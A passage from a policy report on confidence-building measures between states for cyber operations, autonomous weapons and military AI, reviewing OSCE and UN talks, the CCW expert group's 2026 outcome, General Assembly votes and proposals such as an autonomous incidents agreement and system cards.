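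Budgets are a poor substitute for inspections, because the same staff and software often serve defence, espionage and attack. Pleil thinks budgets could still show trends when combined with other information, such as which skills a state is recruiting, which cyber units it has created and how much it pays companies that sell attack tools. Governments already have this information about themselves.

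The difficulty of inspection explains why the cyber measures have no verification, but not why they lack declarations, because a state can declare something that nobody will check. States do this with the biological forms. The UN unit that collects the forms stresses that they are not a tool for assessing compliance, and CBW Events reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail to be used that way.

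A more important difference is probably that the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have given up the weapons. A government that lists its defence laboratories supports its claim to have nothing else. States have not promised to give up cyber operations. According to Hitchens and Gallagher, many advanced states have adopted doctrines that include disruptive cyber operations, some of them for first use in war. A government that declared its cyber units would be describing forces it intends to keep and perhaps use.

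These forces are also hard to separate from intelligence services, because both need people who can find flaws and enter foreign networks. Pleil thinks this overlap is one reason multilateral talks generally avoid the subject. Few governments would agree to a reporting form on attack units if it also revealed details about their intelligence services.

### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

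Even governments willing to fill in a form disagree at a basic level about what belongs on it. Western governments usually use "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of networks, computers and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the content that networks carry. Hitchens and Gallagher explain that both governments often call information spread by political opponents a weapon, because it can weaken national unity and the government's legitimacy. Russia and China have sought a treaty that would include a right to police such content at home, which Western states see as a threat to freedom of information.

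If the OSCE asked its members to list their "information weapons", an official in London might think of a program that shuts down a power station. An official in Moscow might expect the British list to include broadcasters and support for opposition groups, and would regard a list without them as dishonest. The exchange would leave both governments more suspicious.

This well-documented dispute is why states write "ICT" and why the OSCE collects national definitions but has given up on common ones. Even neutral-sounding words cause disagreement. The head of Israel's cyber bureau once said of a proposed ban on attacking critical infrastructure that some states "will define everything as critical".

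States that disagree about terms can still exchange some technical information. In 1987 the biological experts agreed in a single meeting on guidelines for when a disease outbreak is unusual enough to report. Hitchens and Gallagher similarly suggest avoiding the problem by classifying cyber incidents by their effects. One group would contain attacks that disrupt an organisation's systems, and the other those that steal information. Each would have five subcategories, based on which part of the systems the attack damaged or where the attacker found the information. Russia and the United States could use this scheme to report a disabled power grid without agreeing on what a cyberweapon is. It would not settle the argument over political content, since a propaganda campaign neither disrupts a network nor steals data from it.

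Some states also object to discussing military uses at all. The UN expert group of 2016–2017 did not agree on a report because its members could not settle how the rules on self-defence and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. Cuba then accused some nations of "seeking to convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". A form for declaring military cyber units would invite the same accusation, because it would treat such units as a normal part of a state's forces.

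### What happened to the technical proposals

States did bring technical proposals to the UN's second working group. At its March 2023 session, Kazakhstan and the Czech Republic raised coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the procedure that Bernat set out for the OECD. Malaysia mentioned the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that many security teams already use. A message marked red is for its recipients only, amber and green allow progressively wider sharing, and "clear" removes the limits. Mexico wanted closer cooperation among national computer incident response teams.

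Vulnerability disclosure got further than the other technical proposals. The working group's 2023 report included it in a list of proposals with varying levels of support and left room for more discussion. China later argued for it as a way to strengthen trust in products and reduce the risk of escalation during incidents. Yet the 2024 and 2025 reports contain no text on disclosure as a CBM. Their advice on disclosure is in the guidance on norms, so some of the technical content missing from the UN's CBMs is in another chapter of the same reports.

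The handling labels never became a separate measure, though the directory's consent rule serves a similar purpose. Ghana, Colombia and Mexico later explored a measure on technical cooperation, but the final texts mention the response teams mainly in connection with the directory.

The directory shows that states can agree on a good deal of detail. Early in the talks, some states suggested test messages and simulation exercises but won little support. Once everyone had accepted the directory, states returned to the same ideas as ways to make it work and adopted them. Dominioni thinks these details would probably have been harder to discuss if states had not already agreed on the directory.

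None of these proposals would have required a government to reveal anything about its own forces. Vulnerability disclosure comes closest, because it could put pressure on intelligence services that keep software flaws secret. Its supporters included both China and the Netherlands. The proposals about a state's own capabilities won no wider backing. A proposal's subject therefore seems to have mattered more than how technical it was.

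The consensus rule made it easy to keep technical detail out of the cyber measures. Pleil finds that negotiators first looked for wording every state could accept and left the practical details for later. At the UN, delegations seldom attacked a proposal openly. More often they called it an idea for future consideration, and it then dropped out of the text, so a government that disliked transparency about military units did not have to explain why.

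### Staff, existing networks and ageing words

The other explanations have less evidence, though many delegations are short of specialists. In the UN talks, developing countries and small states repeatedly asked for training, and some delegations opposed new measures because they would overburden states with limited time and resources. In the biological talks, some delegations usually have only one person available. Short-staffed governments have good reason to resist long forms, and delegates at the 2025 biological talks expected a heavier reporting burden to reduce the number of returns.

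A shortage of staff can explain why a state doesn't complete a form, but not why the cyber measures have no detailed form to complete. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention adopted declaration forms even though many of them could not complete them for decades. The governments with the most to declare about cyber operations also tend to have plenty of engineers. The United States and China, which both have the necessary experts, were among the early doubters of the UN directory.

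Technical teams already exchange data through their own networks, and under the directory's rules states should take existing directories of response teams into account. Some people also argue that these teams regard the diplomatic measures as repetition. The worries about overlap raised at the UN are little evidence of this, because they came from diplomats rather than engineers. More importantly, response teams share data about attacks on the people they protect, but they do not tell one another what their own governments' attack units are doing, so their networks do not fill the gap.

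The biological forms offer the best evidence that technical wording goes out of date. A cyber form could become outdated even faster. If the OSCE had asked states in 2013 to count their malicious programs, the answers would have missed any unit that had since learned to attack using the victim's own software. Short, general measures avoid this problem, and states that adopt one can change the procedures under it without reopening the text. But Dominioni does not list outdated wording among the reasons proposals failed at the UN, so durability may be an unintended benefit of vague measures.

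### Whether the omission is a strength

The best-supported explanation is that governments do not want to disclose their own military capabilities, and consensus rules prevent other states from forcing them to. The fate of the UN proposals is direct evidence for this, and the OSCE drafts of 2012, which mentioned doctrine before the final text dropped it, are consistent with it. The next best-supported explanation is the dispute over terminology, which has blocked common definitions and would make any reporting form contentious. Governments probably refuse most firmly to reveal how a particular tool works because the tool would lose its value, but they have withheld much more than that.

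Some researchers see an advantage in how little the measures demand. Hitchens and Gallagher credit the OSCE with avoiding some of the UN experts' problems by concentrating on practical cooperation instead of the larger political disputes. Pleil's argument that dialogue itself builds trust supports a similar conclusion. On this view, a demand for technical detail would have driven Russia or the United States away, and a thin text that both accept is better than a thorough one that either rejects. The OSCE's cyber meetings have outlasted most of the work under the Vienna Document, which demands far more. The biological talks also show the risk of asking for more, since Russia's proposals there included a complaint about other states' laboratories.

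Hitchens and Gallagher support this argument but acknowledge that "vague language" and national security concerns have crippled the implementation of cyber agreements. Rivals can talk for years without learning anything that would help them interpret an attack.

Hitchens and Gallagher suggest looking to the OSCE's past. The forum behind the modest Helsinki measures kept meeting when superpower arms control talks broke down in the early 1980s, and it agreed on the much stricter Stockholm Document eleven years after Helsinki. The first OSCE cyber measures are thirteen years old, and states have added no new ones since 2016.

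## Confidence building in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 but have not agreed on a set of CBMs for them. Europe took less time to move from the CBMs in the Helsinki Final Act (1975) to the stronger ones in the Stockholm Document (1986). Many governments support CBMs for autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether these should lead to a treaty, accompany one or make one unnecessary.

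### Two places to talk

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the weapons covered by its protocols include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts then took over. Like the expert groups on ICT, it decides by consensus, but unlike them it is open to all 128 members of the convention.

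Because the convention deals with humanitarian law, delegates mostly discuss whether an army can use such weapons lawfully, for instance whether a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer. CBMs address the separate danger that a neighbouring state will misread what the drone is doing. Even if an army follows every rule on protecting civilians, its drone could start a crisis by crossing a border at a tense moment.

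The UN General Assembly has discussed military AI as a whole since 2024. These discussions can cover tank software that ranks targets while the crew approves every shot. The autonomous weapons talks would probably leave such software out. The General Assembly's discussions also cover systems such as Maven, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

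The Assembly votes by majority, so it can hold a debate that Russia or the United States opposes. Its resolutions on such matters are not binding, however, so it cannot make either country disclose anything.

### Before, beside or instead of a treaty

The expert group put CBMs on its timetable in March 2023 and March 2024. Puscas found that each state's comments on them matched its general position on a treaty.

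The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, said in a 2022 working paper that CBMs should not substitute for a legally binding instrument. Pakistan similarly argued in a March 2023 proposal that CBMs have meaning alongside binding rules, which they complement but do not replace.

The United Kingdom told the group that month that a binding instrument "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement" for reducing risks and building confidence. It added that CBMs would not rule out a treaty, and that states would still need CBMs to implement one. Türkiye wanted a step-by-step approach that gave CBMs priority, so that states could make progress on the remaining issues. Russia referred to CBMs in a 2022 paper only as part of regional and global collective security.

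The British argument is sound but limited. Suppose a treaty banned weapons that their operators cannot control, and a drone then crossed a border at night and destroyed a fuel depot. The treaty would help lawyers decide later whether the drone's owner had broken the law. But the government that lost the depot would need to know that night whether the drone had malfunctioned. To find out, it would need a contact on the other side and some reason to believe the answer.

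The Non-Aligned Movement's concern is also reasonable. A government that opposes a treaty can offer CBMs as proof of good faith and spend years discussing them. But the two sides are closer than they sound, since Pakistan accepts that CBMs complement a treaty and the United Kingdom accepts that they do not preclude one. They mostly disagree about which should come first, and there are precedents for both orders. The Stockholm measures came four years before the treaty that capped tanks and artillery in Europe. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force eleven years before its members agreed on their yearly exchange of information, and the low number of returns shows that states do not always carry out the CBMs attached to a treaty.

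Puscas found that states had not discussed the content or format of CBMs for AI at length, and UNIDIR ran a workshop and a survey in 2024 to start that discussion.

### What the experts agreed

In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven Guiding Principles drawn up by the expert group. They agreed, for instance, that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that risk assessment should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons. None of the principles commits a state to share information with other states. An army could test a drone in fog, correct the faults it found and have its lawyers review the weapon, in line with the principles, without telling its neighbours.

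In 2023 the members gave the group a new task, to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft by its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Two days later Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) noted that the group had not published it, so the early accounts came from people who had attended the talks.

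In den Bosch presented the result to the convention's members the following week. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said the elements include a description of autonomous weapons and a requirement for human control and judgement. They also include measures on accountability and on reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on a requirement that the use of such a weapon, and its anticipated effects, can be understood. He did not mention any exchange of information between states, though he did not go through every paragraph.

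According to Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, the final text no longer referred to the design and development of the weapons, or to whether their operation is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* cites the organisation in a Greek-language account of reporting by *The Washington Post*. According to the *Post*, the United States and Russia had pressed for changes to provisions that had broad support.

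Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and so has reason to stress what the text lost, but other evidence supports its account. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Some of the technical wording had been in dispute for longer. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, participants in consultations before the group's March session complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

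Traceability matters most for confidence building. If a weapon is traceable, its owner can reconstruct afterwards why it fired, for example from stored sensor images and a record of what the operator saw. These records may be the only evidence, because a drone has no pilot whose conversations others could intercept, as happened in the 2022 incident over the Black Sea. A commitment to keep such records would not oblige a state to share them, but it would ensure that the state could do so if it wanted to.

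Russia told the September meeting that human control over these weapons is important, but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. If each government chooses its own method, others can learn about it only if that government tells them. An exchange of national rules on human control, close to what Egel proposed for the OSCE, would therefore be compatible with Russia's position, although Russia's delegate didn't suggest one.

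### The compromise of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiating binding rules.

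The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that the United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

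The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Any member could have blocked the decision, so it is probably close to the most that Russia and the United States would accept.

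The instrument's legal form is still undecided, and the choice also affects CBMs. If the experts recommend a treaty, states could add CBMs to help carry it out, as Pakistan and the United Kingdom both envisage. If they recommend a political text, that text would itself be a set of non-binding commitments, much like what the Non-Aligned Movement warned against.

The conference also failed to review how states are carrying out the existing convention. Nakamitsu blamed procedural disagreements and called the failure very unfortunate at a time of growing conflict. Beforehand, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that Russia was fighting over procedure to prevent the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. The war, which also stopped inspections under the Vienna Document, thus threatened to disrupt the weapons talks.

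### The General Assembly's votes

The Netherlands and South Korea raised military AI at the General Assembly in 2024 with a draft resolution. Its catalogue entry, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists 22 initial sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Member states expressed concern about miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. They encouraged one another to pursue efforts at every level but did not commit to a particular measure.

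The table below shows four of the votes on AI and autonomous weapons held between 2024 and 2026. Each took place in the UN General Assembly or in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, committee | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025, Assembly | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
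| December 2025, Assembly | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| October 2026, committee | Negotiations on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The December 2025 figures are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. That month, the United Kingdom and France supported a debate on military AI in general, but in the other vote they opposed a demand for human control over nuclear command systems. China neither voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI nor abstained.

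The United States went from supporting to opposing UN resolutions on military AI within a year. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, cites the US explanation that the 2025 resolution could lead to a global system of "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution provided for little more than a three-day meeting in Geneva and a factual summary. Washington evidently objected to where such talks might lead, and it could raise the same objection to a UN list of CBMs, however mild.

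The Secretary-General published the UN's first report on military AI in 2025, and states were invited to base their meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 on it. The United States did not attend. Klare reports that the options included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information exchanges. Participants reached no consensus on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

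Of these three options, only information exchanges would count as a transparency measure. Russia's reported objection did not cover them, since they would be voluntary. But a useful exchange would have to specify at least some of what states should share, such as who approves an AI system for combat or whom to call after an accident. If states were simply invited to "share information" about military AI, a state could send its civilian AI strategy. OSCE states have the same freedom to choose what they send under the cyber measures. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states use the months before the Assembly's autumn session to consider what should follow.

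### The summits and the US declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea drew on a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) traces the 2024 resolution to a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than fifty governments endorsed that call, including the United States and China. The hosts had not invited Russia.

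At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments negotiated a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that it covered risk assessments, human control and ways to use CBMs to manage risks, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed it, as KBS World's *Conferencia en Seúl sobre IA militar llama a mantener el control humano* reports. China and Israel were among the 35 that did not. The text lost China's support when it became more specific about CBMs, though China's reasons may have had nothing to do with that passage. The blueprint is not binding and set up no contact list or reporting form.

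Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of 85 countries endorsed its final document, and this time both the United States and China stayed out. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR had warned in Seoul that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". The drop in support is consistent with his warning, but the change of government in Washington probably explains the American decision better.

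In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025), who coordinates an expert commission linked to the summits, sees CBMs as a way out of the deadlock. She thinks the talks have stalled because AI keeps changing, governments are secretive about opaque systems that might shift the balance of power, nobody has settled what the talks should produce, and states are reluctant to accept limits that don't bind their rivals. She suggests borrowing from the EU's AI Act by concentrating on specific risks, involving companies and creating an oversight body that works with information.

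The advice to start with risks is useful, because two governments can discuss a misidentified target without agreeing on a definition of AI. The oversight body is less promising, because the AI Act is a law among 27 states that already share courts and institutions, while rival armies have no comparable authority to report to. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

The United States launched its own text at the 2023 summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it later that year. More than fifty states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia or China. Endorsing states agree to make the methods, data and documentation behind their military AI transparent to their own defence personnel, who can then audit it. They also agree to release "appropriate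 information" about how they are carrying out the declaration.

Only the second commitment gives other governments anything, and each state decides what is appropriate. The first comes much closer to technical detail. If an army kept documentation that its own staff could audit, it could use those records after an accident and show some of them to a neighbour. Without them, it could only ask the neighbour to trust its word. The declaration could therefore be a first step towards a CBM, but for now it is mainly a standard for good internal practice. The United States, which wrote it, has since voted against the Assembly's resolution and missed the Geneva meeting, so other endorsers have less reason to expect American reporting.

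### UNIDIR's centre and forum

UNIDIR set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva in June 2026. The centre's subjects include military command systems, autonomous weapons, the testing of AI systems and crisis management. In October, UNIDIR added a forum on military AI with support from Switzerland and Pakistan. Arab48's *تحذيرات من فقدان السيطرة البشرية* (2026) says that the forum is open to institutions rather than individuals, and that it cannot bind states or restrict weapons. According to Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg*, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the institute's funders include all five official nuclear powers. The United States and Russia thus both fund an institute that promotes discussion of military AI, although both voted against the General Assembly's resolution on it.

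WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) lists the three parts of the forum's work. One deals with armed groups that use AI to plan attacks and organise supplies. The other two concern confidence between states more directly.

UNIDIR plans an "AI security lexicon" to clarify terms such as autonomy, safety and security, which governments and companies use in different ways. Russian and Chinese each normally use a single word for both safety and security, so an American official who proposed talks on "AI safety" might mean software that fails by accident, while a Russian counterpart might also think of enemy attacks. UNIDIR has a better chance of finishing its lexicon than the OSCE had with its common cyber definitions, because researchers do not need the consent of every government, but governments would be free to ignore the result. The lexicon would probably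 be most useful as a record of how each side uses the terms, which would at least help negotiators notice when they are talking about different things.

UNIDIR is also working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI. UNIDIR reasons that a company's choices of design, training data and tests largely determine whether an army can rely on the system. Microsoft, Hitachi America, a Japanese defence technology foundation and others that asked not to be named are contributing. The project comes closer to technical detail than most of the diplomatic talks, and covers the military uses that the OECD's questions to companies leave out.

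Governments could use the guidelines when they buy AI. For example, the army with the target-ranking software might contractually require its supplier to test the software in fog and report every civilian vehicle the software marked as a target. The army would still decide whether to share those results with a neighbouring state.

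## Measures proposed for military AI and how states rated them

Researchers have been more specific than governments about what armies could tell one another about AI. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that Cold War information-sharing arrangements could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre listed possible measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They offered the measures as ideas to examine and set out the drawbacks of each.

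They worried that armies afraid of falling behind would cut testing short, and that their rivals would then do the same. They also worried that nobody would know what an autonomous system's behaviour meant. If a captain fires on a foreign ship, the other government can at least assume that a person decided to shoot. If an uncrewed boat fires, the cause could be an order, a fault, or software following instructions written for a different situation. Commanders who lost the radio link to the boat could not call it back, even after a ceasefire.

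### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's best-known proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on rules for how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave around one another's forces. They would also share information about plans to send such systems into disputed areas. Their armed forces would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. States would have to write the rules down, but the agreement need not be legally binding.

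Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. Each might tell the other which weeks its boats will be there, keep them an agreed distance from the other's ships, and program them never to simulate an attack, which the 1972 agreement already forbade crews to do. If a boat came too close, an officer could call the other navy and ask whether anyone had ordered the approach.

The main advantage is that each navy could use radar to check whether the other's boat kept its distance, without seeing any software. This avoids the problem that makes cyber capabilities hard to verify, but it only works for behaviour that outsiders can see. The tank software that ranks targets for its crew does nothing visible from across the border until the crew fires, so rules of this kind would hardly affect it.

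Horowitz and Scharre also draw on maritime prize law, which from the twelfth century developed rules on which ships a captain could attack and how ships had to identify themselves. Captains were out of contact for long periods, much like a drone without a radio link. Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are those that a state harms itself by breaking. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender teaches its enemies to fight to the death. They suggest a rule that autonomous systems fire only if fired on first. A government could announce this policy on its own, and if every government did so, two machines that met by accident would not start a battle.

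Such rules can collapse in wartime. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so navies abandoned it. Navies might also abandon a rule against drones firing first if drones that wait for the first shot rarely survive it.

The record of similar agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several CBMs, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had agreed in 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, cited the 1972 agreement in arguing for CBMs with the United States that would include military AI.

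Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, later gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop for governments, armed forces and scholars. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on CBMs for uncrewed systems that day than ever before, which suggests that little work had been done on the idea.

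### Markings, closed areas and nuclear weapons

Three other proposals by Horowitz and Scharre also concern encounters between forces, or limits on what forces may do. One is for armies to mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how independently they are operating. But an army could easily put the wrong light on a drone, since a light proves nothing about the software, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath is displaying the actual weapons. "Level of autonomy" is also vague, and some operators have misunderstood their own equipment. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

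States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. But incidents are most likely where two states claim the same territory, and a government that keeps its drones out may appear to be giving up its claim.

The nuclear powers could promise that a human will make every decision to launch, and that no uncrewed aircraft or submarine will carry nuclear weapons. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no state had deployed such a craft, though Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A promise not to build something is easier to make before anyone has it. The promise of human control would be harder to get from a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and wants a system that can retaliate automatically, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system reportedly could in part. Horowitz and Scharre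 think cheating would do little damage, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control, but for the same reason the promise might change little.

Closed areas and the nuclear promises are constraint measures. The OSCE and UN cyber lists contain none.

### Publishing how armies test AI

Horowitz and Scharre come closest to technical detail when they discuss testing. They suggest that states publish how they test military AI without revealing the abilities of particular systems. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other states to carry out strict reviews but not sharing its own.

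For the tank's targeting software, an army would publish something like its answer to the OECD's question about deployment, again without the error rate.

Publishing good test methods could help a rival build better weapons. A government would have to decide whether it was safer to face an enemy whose AI works or one whose AI fails unpredictably. Horowitz and Scharre think states could limit the risk of helping a rival by sharing only the outline of their procedures. But leaving out details that would help a rival's engineers also gives a worried neighbour less information.

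They also propose common international standards for testing, public statements by national leaders on its importance, and joint civilian research on AI safety, similar to the US–Soviet Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975. Statements are the easiest of these measures to adopt, but a government that praises responsible AI while using AI for repression could discredit the whole norm.

### What a workshop with AI companies proposed

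OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. The participants focused on foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 that developers can adapt to many tasks. Companies build most of these models, so much of the disclosure would come from them.

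| Measure | Who would share | With whom | What they would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Governments | Rival governments | Who or what caused an incident, and which actions would cross a line |
| Incident sharing | Companies and governments | A common database or response body | Failures, unexpected abilities and large-scale misuse |
| Model and system cards | Developers | Policymakers and outside experts | Intended uses, limits and results of red-teaming |
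| Content provenance and watermarks | Developers and governments | Anyone who sees the content | That AI produced or edited it, and often which model |
| Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises | Companies, governments and experts | One another | Weaknesses in models, and how each side would respond to a crisis |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Companies | Other companies | Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests |

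System cards would contain the most technical detail. Shoker and colleagues want cards for defence systems to cover the risk that operators trust the machine too much. They describe how the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system at first identified the plane as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby US ship had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis's identification over his own. A card warning of such deference might have helped foreign governments interpret the attack, and perhaps helped the crews prevent it.

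However, a rival could not check whether a military system card was true, and a government could have reasons to exaggerate or hide its system's abilities. The proceedings therefore recommend combining cards with joint red-teaming. That would give outsiders some evidence, but a state that won't let foreign inspectors look inside a tank is unlikely to let them attack its software. The proceedings acknowledge that even simulated crises can be difficult to organise in low-trust settings.

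A more modest option in the proceedings is for states to publish their minimum performance standards, the names of the people who must approve a system, or just a list of the abilities that need extra approval. An army could publish that list without telling an enemy when the software is likely to fail.

The participants did not settle how incident sharing would work, including which behaviour counts as an incident, why a company would report its own failures, and how anyone could check the reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Some suggested a body like the computer emergency response teams, and other industries have used anonymous reports and trusted third parties. Militaries do sometimes publish reports on their own accidents. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship off Singapore, killing ten sailors. Confusion over new touchscreen controls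 contributed to the accident, and US investigators published a report on it. But no enemy was involved, and the report did not expose a weapon's weaknesses in combat.

Watermarks address a different danger, faked media such as the March 2022 video that showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. A government could promise, without waiting for others, to label any AI-generated material it uses in diplomacy or security. The technology was weak in 2023, since ordinary image compression could remove some watermarks. Shoker and colleagues add that some states prefer tools whose use others cannot trace, so they would have little interest in labels.

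Sharing tests for dangerous requests, such as whether a model refuses to help someone make a nerve agent, is mostly a matter between companies. Export rules restrict some of the relevant scientific information, so many companies test their models only with material the rules do not cover. A hotline depends entirely on governments and their willingness to answer. According to the proceedings, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

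### Sorting military AI by risk

Romansky looks for a model in the EU's AI Act, which sorts civilian uses of AI into four tiers. The Act bans the most dangerous uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, for instance in hiring or policing, must meet requirements on data quality, risk reduction and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes need labels, and the Act relies on voluntary codes for uses such as spam filters.

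She suggests that states first draw up a shared overview of the risks of military AI and then look for ways to reduce them. For example, they might ban autonomous weapons that facilitate war crimes and allow other systems on conditions. The tank's targeting software would presumably be allowed conditionally. States could agree on these two categories while disclosing very little, because they would classify uses and would not need to list their own equipment.

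The Act also requires developers to document their research and testing and to give the documents to the authorities on request. The nearest military equivalent is in the US declaration, whose endorsers have agreed to make documentation available to their own personnel.

Romansky accepts that outsiders can hardly tell whether a weapon contains AI, how mature that AI is or what it is for. She argues that exchanging information about behaviour can build trust without verification. The OSCE's contact network, which runs without inspections, is limited evidence for this.

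She cites growing support for strict rules on AI in nuclear command as a sign that states can agree on the gravest risks. She made this point in May 2025, before most of the official nuclear powers voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject.

She also compares two expert groups that could advise governments. The commission she coordinates has 18 commissioners and about 40 experts but does not involve industry or experts from key states. The other group, which UNIDIR runs with Microsoft, has 21 members from government, industry and academia. She thinks UNIDIR could convene a standing expert panel. Its new forum on military AI may partly fill that role.

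*Trust by Design?*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, adapts a 2025 framework for industry and calls for trust-building at every stage of an AI system's life. For weapons, this would presumably include built-in record-keeping that makes them traceable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that psychology and the habits of organisations will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. It adds that countries confident that they can strike back after an attack have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. If so, reassuring countries that their nuclear forces would survive an attack could help as much as any disclosure about software.

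### UNIDIR's ten measures

UNIDIR asked governments what they thought of such ideas. It began by dividing AI risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its effects on relations between states (Puscas 2023, *AI and International Security*).

| Group | Risk | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Safety | The tank's software marks a bus as a military vehicle |
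| | Cybersecurity | An enemy tampers with the software's training images |
| | Human–machine interaction | The crew approves every suggestion without looking |
| Global security | Miscalculation | A general relies on a faulty AI estimate of a rival's strength |
| | Escalation | Two drones exchange fire, and both governments send reinforcements |
| | Proliferation | AI helps an armed group to build a weapon |

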